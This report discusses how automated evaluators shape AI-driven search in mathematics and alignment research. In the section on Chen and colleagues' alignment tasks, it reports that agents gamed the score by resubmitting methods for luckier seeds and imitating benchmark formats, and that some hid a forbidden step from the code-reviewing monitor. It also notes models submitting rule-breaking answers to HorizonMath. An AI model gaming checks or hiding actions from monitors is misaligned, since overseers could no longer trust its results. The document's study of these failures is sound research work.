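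Google Cloud's *Use case qualification criteria* adds conditions about the problem itself. For instance, it rules out problems with a linear objective. Many of these have exact evaluators that take little compute, but standard solvers can already find the best answer, so an excellent evaluator is not enough reason to run a search.

The Qwen team judges evaluators on three dimensions. Scalability is whether an evaluator can produce scores cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's intent the scores reflect, and robustness is whether they stay accurate under unusual inputs and pressure from a stronger model. According to *The Verification Horizon*, most evaluators have only two of the three. Unit tests lack faithfulness, language-model judges lack robustness, and human experts lack scalability.

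These dimensions correspond to what a score establishes, the resources it requires and how easily it can be gamed, but there is no separate dimension for noise. This omission matters most for human experts. The NeurIPS committees disagreed on nearly a quarter of papers, so expert review can reflect the right qualities and still be unreliable. Calling language-model judges faithful also seems too generous for research, because their novelty scores match experts' scores poorly.

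The check on 593 spheres has all three of the Qwen team's qualities if the target is a better lower bound. The team was writing about coding agents, whose users can rarely state everything they want, but its argument that no fixed evaluator stays effective as models improve applies more widely. A researcher should therefore test gameability again after switching to a stronger model.

Ding and colleagues rank evidence in eight tiers. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical measurements. The bottom three are human judgment, weak signals and a model's own opinion. Separating human judgment from a model's opinion is more useful than putting both in a single judgment class, because people and models make different errors. Ding and colleagues mention ChemCrow, a chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct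 results from flawed ones.

However, a single ranking leaves out cost, and it can put a precise answer to the wrong question above a rough answer to the right one. For example, a proof of a mistranslated conjecture would still belong in the top tier. Physical measurements can also mislead. A-Lab, an automated laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned how it had identified them. The order of the tiers also depends on the problem. Testing all 13 possible orders of three numbers, including ties, is as conclusive as a proof, but running 1,000 random tests on an ordinary program is not.

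### Changing a problem's class

A problem can change class when someone builds a new evaluator. The change helps only if the new score still agrees with the target.

When candidates are slow to score, a formula that predicts the score can make the problem quick enough to search. In one test of the idea behind Janus, Liu and colleagues wanted to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts losing packets. A language model wrote a formula, which they fitted to 12 simulations. On eight new network settings, the formula was off by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of sender numbers they had tested, compared with 2.1 for the best conventional predictor. The formula only gives an estimate, but it takes almost no time to run.

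A search can repeatedly test candidates by replaying a record of past use. For the matrix routine used to train Gemini, Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix sizes that users had needed, then used half of them for the search and the other half to test the result. The new routine was on average 23 per cent faster than the experts' version and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. A replay works well here because the matrix sizes do not depend on how fast the routine is. It is less reliable when the candidate changes people's behaviour. For example, a better scheduler may encourage users to submit more jobs, but the record contains only the jobs they submitted under the old one.

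Stating a mathematical claim formally can move it from the class of problems scored by judgment to the class scored exactly and with little effort. A proof checker then verifies the proof instead of a referee, and a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches the original claim.

A slower measurement can show whether a quick score is reliable. A battery laboratory comparing charging methods can test cells for 100 cycles, which takes four days, and then keep cycling some of them until they fail. If the early data rank the methods in nearly the same order as the full lifetimes do, the laboratory can use the four-day test to search for better methods. As with any proxy, it still has to check the test by running some later candidates to failure.

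### Ten alignment failures as measured tasks

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Whether a model has become "more honest" is a matter of judgment, but Chen and colleagues turned fixing ten specific failures into tasks that can be scored automatically. The failures include deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests written to get past a model's safety training. Each candidate solution is a program that trains a small language model to avoid one of these failures.

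For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose three to five existing benchmarks. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each to check that it measured the intended behaviour. The score for one benchmark is the closed fraction, the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that training closes:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.7, training has closed 0.4 of the gap to a score of 1. The total score is the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks. Fractions of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 and a geometric mean of 0.43. Fractions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 have the same average but a geometric mean of 0, so a method cannot score well by neglecting one benchmark.

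This problem belongs to the noisy measurement class. The benchmarks average about 200 examples, so a closed fraction like the 0.4 above has a standard error of about 0.06, even if the baseline is exact. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model to grade free-form answers, so those scores depend partly on judgment. But they measure something narrower than whether a model is aligned, such as whether a response helps with a harmful request.

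Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model. A separate program tested the result, and the agents never saw the test examples. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for. When Chen and colleagues optimised for a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over, which supports using several.

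### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers for ideas to score on the same benchmarks. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds.

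On all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. The agents overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports in a summary that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, while the researchers closed 20 per cent.

However, Chen and colleagues give two reasons for not treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so the winner's curse inflates it by an unknown amount.

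The geometric mean probably widened the difference. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities. An idea that improved two benchmarks and slightly worsened a third would score zero, and its author had no chance to fix the third. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' advantage may therefore have come largely from refining a method against the score.

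The agents and the researcher cost similar amounts. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 at the reported $4 an hour each, not counting graphics processors. A researcher paid $150 an hour for eight hours cost $1,200. Agents that started from a human idea in 30 runs did not clearly do better than agents that chose their own direction in another 30.

### What the metric left out

A method could raise the safety score by making the model less useful, so Chen and colleagues also required each method to pass tests of knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. A method failed if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. On the instructions test, which had 200 prompts, each interval extends roughly 6 points either way, so a method failed only if the score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points.

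All ten reported methods passed the gate, but all ten scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no real effect and the ten results were independent, the chance of ten drops would be about one in a thousand. Some of the methods started from the same model and shared its baseline, so the true chance is higher, but the pattern still suggests a real loss. The method that reduced reward hacking also lost 10 points on mathematics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gate only rules out a collapse. Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" therefore goes further than the evidence.

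A stricter gate could use the same 200 prompts. The trained and untrained models both answered them, so comparing their answers prompt by prompt would reveal smaller losses. The search score could also include the loss, which would give the agents a reason to avoid it.

The gameability mark is medium. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. New seeds and test examples would expose this. Others imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed the code. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three for its failure, but the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed.

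Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the result. The trained models did better on almost every failure. This was a separate check because no one had used Petri's scores to select the methods.

In a further experiment, an agent prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Petri to score its attempts. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Because the agent was already using Petri as its score, Petri could no longer serve as an independent check, and the problem had moved back towards needing judgment.

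Some parts of alignment research may be hard to convert this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are vague and hard to supervise, so automated work on them could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Benchmarks help with the failures they cover, but someone still has to judge whether they cover the right ones. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and that they did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training.

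## Does ease of checking predict what search will solve?

The 593 spheres and the 48-product scheme both come from problems whose solutions a computer can check in under a second. If this pattern holds generally, a researcher could look at the evaluator alone and predict what automated search will solve.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), makes this prediction. He claims that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that all tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

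- *Objective truth*: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- *Fast to verify*: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- *Scalable to verify*: the checker can handle many solutions at once.
- *Low noise*: the result of the check is as closely correlated with the solution's quality as possible.
- *Continuous reward*: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Of Wei's criteria, objective truth concerns what a score establishes, while speed and scalability both concern the time and resources that scoring takes. Low noise, in Wei's sense, covers gaming the score as well as chance variation, since both weaken the correlation between score and solution quality. Continuous reward concerns how much can be learned from the scores of candidates that fall short, which is not one of the four properties of an evaluator.

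Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argued in November 2025 that verifiability is the feature that best predicts what neural networks can learn to do well (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says what matters is how far an AI can "practice" a task. To practice, the AI must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

Training improves a model over many similar tasks, whereas a search loop usually leaves the model unchanged and works on one problem. Wei applies his law to both, but one of his arguments works only for training. He notes that most benchmarks mark each answer right or wrong, and that averaging these marks over many questions gives a graded score. A search for a proof of one open conjecture has nothing to average over, so its score stays at zero until it finds a proof.

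### What "possible to solve" leaves to predict

The law is almost empty if "possible to solve" means that AI can find a solution with realistic effort, but it is a bold claim if the phrase means only that a solution exists. Wei also predicts that any solvable problem that meets all five conditions will be solved within a few years. This prediction can be shown wrong only on problems known to have solutions, because on any other problem a defender of the law can say that there may be nothing to find.

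Wei gives the eleven-hexagon problem as an example and says it meets all five conditions. But the evaluator cannot rule out a smaller frame, so AlphaEvolve's arrangement is a new record that may not be optimal. Predicting that search will beat records on problems is much safer than predicting that it will solve them, because a record can be broken many times without anyone reaching the optimum.

Some problems are solvable in principle but not in practice. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, points out that whether 869 spheres fit around a central one in 11 dimensions reduces to a system of equations and inequalities in 9,559 variables. A general procedure can settle any such system, but known versions would take far too long on one of this size.

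### How many checks a search needs

Suppose each candidate independently has a chance p of being a solution. The chance that N candidates include at least one solution is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that any one candidate succeeds, is one in a million. In 1,000 machine-hours, an evaluator can run 5.8 million sphere checks or 6,000 ten-minute evaluations. The chance of finding a success is 99.7 per cent with the fast checks and 0.6 per cent with the slow ones, so in this case the time each check takes determines whether the search is likely to succeed.

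If p is one in a trillion, a search using even the fast checks has only about six chances in a million of succeeding. Fast checks allow roughly a thousand times as many candidates as slow ones, which makes up for a p that is a thousand times smaller, but problems can differ in difficulty by far more than that. Generating that many candidates with a language model would also cost millions of dollars, so fast checks help most when a program generates the candidates.

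A fast checker also has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts every real solution but also one failure in a thousand. If the probability p that a candidate is a solution is one in a million, a million candidates will contain about one solution and produce about 1,000 false acceptances, so only about 0.1 per cent of the accepted candidates will be right. For half of them to be right, the false acceptance rate must fall to about p. A second check with the same error rate would achieve this if its errors were independent of the first check's errors.

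The numerical check of a formula in HorizonMath (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*) cannot detect hard-coded numbers or numerical integration. The rules forbid both, so a language model also inspects each answer. In one set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 50 answers that passed the numerical check but broke the rules, compared with 10 solutions that counted.

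False acceptances are a concern even with Lean proofs. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) includes some unsolved problems in its benchmark. If the checkers accept a proof of one, the team reviews the formal statement before claiming a result, because an error in the statement is more likely than new mathematics.

### Easy to check and hard to find

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, distinguishes finding an answer from checking one. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, or piece of evidence, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that NP also contains problems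 outside P. Those problems would have certificates that are easy to check but no fast general method of finding them.

Factoring is a familiar example of a problem whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are the factors of 8,051, but finding them takes some searching. For the numbers used in cryptography, which can have more than 600 digits, the multiplication still takes almost no time, but no known method could find the factors on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The research organisation Epoch AI uses factoring to explain how it can test for a breakthrough. According to its *About FrontierMath*, experts believe that factoring certain large integers within a time limit is impossible without a general mathematical advance, and a program can easily verify that a system has done it. The factors exist, so a search fails here only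 for lack of a fast method. Someone may still discover one, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

Inverting a cryptographic hash is harder to reconcile with the law. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Suppose someone picks a secret input and publishes its hash. A solution exists, and a computer can check a guess in about a microsecond. But a random guess has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching. A computer that made a trillion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁷ of success.

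This problem meets Wei's first three conditions, and an evaluator could return a graded score by counting the output bits that match. However, changing one bit of the input unpredictably changes about half of the output bits, so a guess that matches 200 bits is no closer to the secret than one that matches 128. Wei could reply that such a score does not measure quality, so the problem fails his other conditions. The law would still hold, but a researcher would have to know how the candidates relate to one another, and cannot learn that from how quickly and accurately they can be checked.

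When partial progress does lead to a solution, a graded score can help more than a fast check. Suppose a solution requires three improvements, and each new candidate has a 1-in-100 chance of making the next one. If the evaluator only passes candidates with all three, a candidate written from scratch has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If it scores each improvement, the search can keep that improvement and build on it. The search then needs about 300 candidates on average, so the 6,000 slow evaluations, which had a 0.6 per cent chance of success with pass-or-fail scoring, would almost certainly be enough.

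Packing problems often let a search improve a solution step by step, though it can still get stuck on an arrangement that no small change improves. Proof checkers, however, don't score partial progress toward a proof.

### When checking is harder than generating

Wei acknowledges that some solutions take longer to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest a new diet in seconds, but testing whether it is healthy takes years. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues more broadly that checking is not generally easier than generating. His example is a computer program that halts, or eventually stops. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

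Generating a program can be easier than checking one because the person generating it can choose an easy one, while the checker has to handle any program they are given. Similarly, multiplying two large primes immediately produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two.

One reply to Wentworth is that a checker can refuse unclear cases. If it is hard to tell whether a program halts, the person who asked for it can send it back and request one without loops. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches high can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring one that is barely tall enough. Another reply is that the checker can require the generator to supply evidence, such as a proof that the program halts or the two prime factors of a product. The definition of NP assumes this kind of evidence.

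Wentworth answers that these replies fail when a claim covers every possible input or when someone is trying to fool the checker. If a reviewer finds a security flaw in a program, others can usually confirm it quickly. Confirming that no flaws remain is much harder, and fixing the reported ones does not show that the program is secure. He adds that people would rarely notice when a bad solution had fooled them, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

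In a search loop, the replies work well when candidates can include certificates, but otherwise Wentworth's objection applies, because selection favours whatever the evaluator wrongly accepts. Requiring evidence also makes acceptable candidates rarer. If one candidate in 10,000 is right, but only one in 100 of those includes evidence that the checker can use, the chance of an acceptable candidate falls to one in a million.

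Lean can check a formal proof without human help, but producing that proof can be a much larger task for a system than finding the argument. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof, generated by an OpenAI model, that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code to formalize. The written proof could cite a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked, so the formal version had to derive that theorem.

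### Results on sets of open problems

Testing the law requires counting attempts as well as successes. The first AlphaEvolve paper reported improvements on 13 of more than 50 mathematical problems, but Davis noted that it stated only those 13, so outsiders could not compare them with the problems where AlphaEvolve made no improvement. He also asked for the human time, number of attempts and computing resources used for both the successes and the failures.

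In their later paper on 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to Wang and colleagues. The paper also describes some failures, including a search for a counterexample to Sendov's conjecture. Yao and colleagues now list that conjecture among the problems solved in 2026.

Newer benchmarks fix a list of problems in advance. HorizonMath has 113 in its latest version, although other papers give 101. Ten already have known solutions. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports the first results. The table gives the best single-model result on each set.

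| Problems | How the evaluator checks an answer | Attempts by each model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath, 103 unsolved problems | Matches a known value, beats a record or has the required properties | One per problem | 6 (6%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 conjectures | Proof or disproof in Lean | One per conjecture, up to $300 | 2 (3%) |
| OEIS Open, 492 conjectures | Proof or disproof in Lean | One per conjecture, up to $50 | 147 (30%) |
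| OEIS Open, random 100 | Proof or disproof in Lean | One per conjecture, up to $200 | 44 (44%) |
| OpenFrontiers, 40 recently solved problems | Proof or disproof in Lean, accepted by two checkers | One per problem, up to 3 hours, no internet | 7 (18%) |

Epoch AI's other set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had 50 problems in July 2026, each with its own checking program. Epoch AI runs each model four times per problem but does not publish percentage scores. One solved problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668 by 668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows quickly, but nobody had found such a matrix until August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* (2026) provisionally credits the solution to AI, based on a report from an Anthropic researcher that named three people and Claude.

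The method of checking also limits which problems a collection can include. Erdős's first problem concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of numbers has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. He conjectured that the largest number must be at least c × 2ⁿ for some fixed positive c. No single set can refute this, because any one set satisfies the bound if c is small enough, so a program that checks one set at a time could not verify a disproof. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture with a Lean proof that covers an infinite family of sets. That attempt cost $405, so it does not count towards the two solutions in the table.

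### Similar checkers, different success rates

OEIS Open and FrontierMath Erdős both require Lean proofs, so their answers are about equally easy to check. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 per cent of the random OEIS subset with $200 per conjecture, but none of the 68 Erdős conjectures with $300 each. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 43 per cent of the OEIS subset and none of the Erdős conjectures. If every Erdős conjecture had the same chance of being resolved, 68 failures would put that chance below about 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ease of checking can't explain a difference this large. The Erdős conjectures are harder, and some may also need more theory that Lean's library lacks.

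On the HorizonMath benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol in its strongest set-up solved 7 of the 10 problems with known solutions but 6 of the 103 unsolved ones. Some known solutions may have been in its training data, so the difference may not come from difficulty alone.

OpenFrontiers is the best test of what happens when a solution is known to exist. All 40 problems in the table have a solution that a computer can check. Seven models each solved between zero and seven of them without retrieving outside information. Across all runs without access to the live web, the models produced 53 accepted proofs, but 44 were for the same three problems, which people had first solved with short constructions. The models solved only one of the 21 problems rated most important, and they solved it once.

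When the models had access to the live web, the best result rose to 27 of 40, and nearly all of the gain came from fetching published solutions. No model solved any of the ten problems that were still open.

However, three hours is short compared with Wei's few years. Elsewhere, AI systems had already produced the key mathematics for 27 of the 40 solutions, mostly with unknown budgets. All 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) were open in August 2026, but it lists 17 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. This speed supports the prediction that checkable problems will be solved within years, but the improvement came from stronger models or more effort, since the checks did not become any easier during those months.

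Problems without an automatic check can also be easier for AI than problems with one. In October 2026 First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and thirty experts met for two days to grade the answers. One system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. A pre-release version of Astra had solved only two of the 68 Erdős conjectures within the budget. The models did better on the problems that were harder to check, probably because those problems were known to have short solutions. Training on checkable mathematics may still have given the models the skills to solve them, so the result is stronger evidence against using checkability to rank problems than against Wei's claim about training.

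### Why more attempts may not help

The formula for N candidates assumes that each has the same chance of success. Results on Erdős conjectures suggest that the chance varies widely from one problem to another. After the main test, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Including the main test, it resolved five conjectures, with these success rates:

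- Problem 74: 6 of 6 attempts
- Problem 126: 4 of 4
- Problem 1: 2 of 4
- Problems 548 and 571: 1 of 3 each

Astra completed two to five attempts on each of another 56 conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, and the probability of six successes in a row on problem 74 would be less than one in a million. Astra could evidently resolve some conjectures, while most seem to have been far harder for it. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or $44,000 for each conjecture resolved.

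OEIS Open shows a similar spread. Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures resolved rises by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, which implies about 6 points for a fourfold increase. If the 30 per cent success rate at $50 came from an equal chance on every conjecture, four independent attempts at each would resolve 76 per cent. One long attempt is not the same as four separate ones, but the slow rise is what one would expect if the easy conjectures are resolved first and the rest are much harder.

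### How selection affects the evidence

Wei supports his law by noting that AI has solved most benchmarks that are easy to verify. He also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks have difficulty becoming popular. His evidence therefore includes few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so it cannot show that AI succeeded on the other tasks because they were easy to verify.

The kind of problem could also explain both why some open problems are easy to check and why AI solves them. Epoch AI acknowledges that requiring a checking program favours problems that ask for a concrete object or algorithm, and says that AI may be especially well suited to these.

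Other choices affect how hard the problems are. The team that assembled the OEIS conjectures asked a language model for ones that were not famous and were good candidates for automated proof. HorizonMath excludes problems that standard algorithms can solve, and FrontierMath: Open Problems accepts only those that have resisted serious attempts. A success rate on any of these sets describes problems chosen that way, not checkable problems in general.

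How much attention a problem has already received makes a particularly large difference. A checkable problem that many mathematicians have tried is likely to be hard, while a neglected one may need only a small change to a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom report that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and had straightforward solutions. Exceptions include the unit distance conjecture, which was famous and the subject of many papers. A fair comparison would match checkable and uncheckable problems by how much work people had already done on them.

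Unreported failures can make success look more common than it is. The mathematician Terence Tao has warned that people announce AI's successes but not its failures. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent, mostly on easier problems. At 1.5 per cent, a thousand attempts would produce 15 successes and 985 failures that few people hear about.

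A fixed list of problems helps only if its record remains complete. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced that AI had solved a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from its list because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. It also removed two problems whose checking programs might miss correct solutions, and later a third because a counterexample small enough to check might not exist. These corrections are reasonable, but they change the success rate after some results are known. Epoch AI also stopped showing failed attempts on its website in June 2026.

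Checkability also affects which successes people recognise. A program can confirm a Hadamard matrix of order 668 the same day a system produces it, but experts may take years to agree on an equally good theory in a field without clear tests, or may never read it. Even if AI solved both kinds of problem equally often, the record would contain more solutions to the checkable kind.

### Separating the evaluator from the search method

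An evaluator can help even without a search loop, by picking out the best of many independent candidates. Suppose each candidate a model proposes has a 1 per cent chance of being right. Choosing one of 100 candidates at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, while checking all 100 with an exact evaluator finds a solution 63 per cent of the time. If a loop that also builds on earlier scores succeeds 75 per cent of the time with the same model and number of evaluations, the evaluator has added 62 percentage points and the loop has added 12.

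Novikov and colleagues came close to this comparison when they tested AlphaEvolve with its evolutionary loop switched off. The results were worse, which suggests that building on earlier candidates helped, at least on two problems with informative scores.

The results on OEIS Open show that a strong model can do well without an elaborate search. AlphaProof Nexus, which uses an evolutionary search, resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures. Adamczewski's basic agent, a language model with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports its remaining budget, resolved 147 at a similar cost per solution. The results do not show that evolution is worse than repeated sampling with the same model, because AlphaProof Nexus mainly used Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the best basic agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which came out about three months later.

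Adamczewski compared different agents that used the same models and proof checker. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent that could delegate work improved the results on the random subset. The basic agent could already compile its unfinished proofs and correct the errors Lean reported, so it used the checker throughout each attempt, unlike plain repeated sampling.
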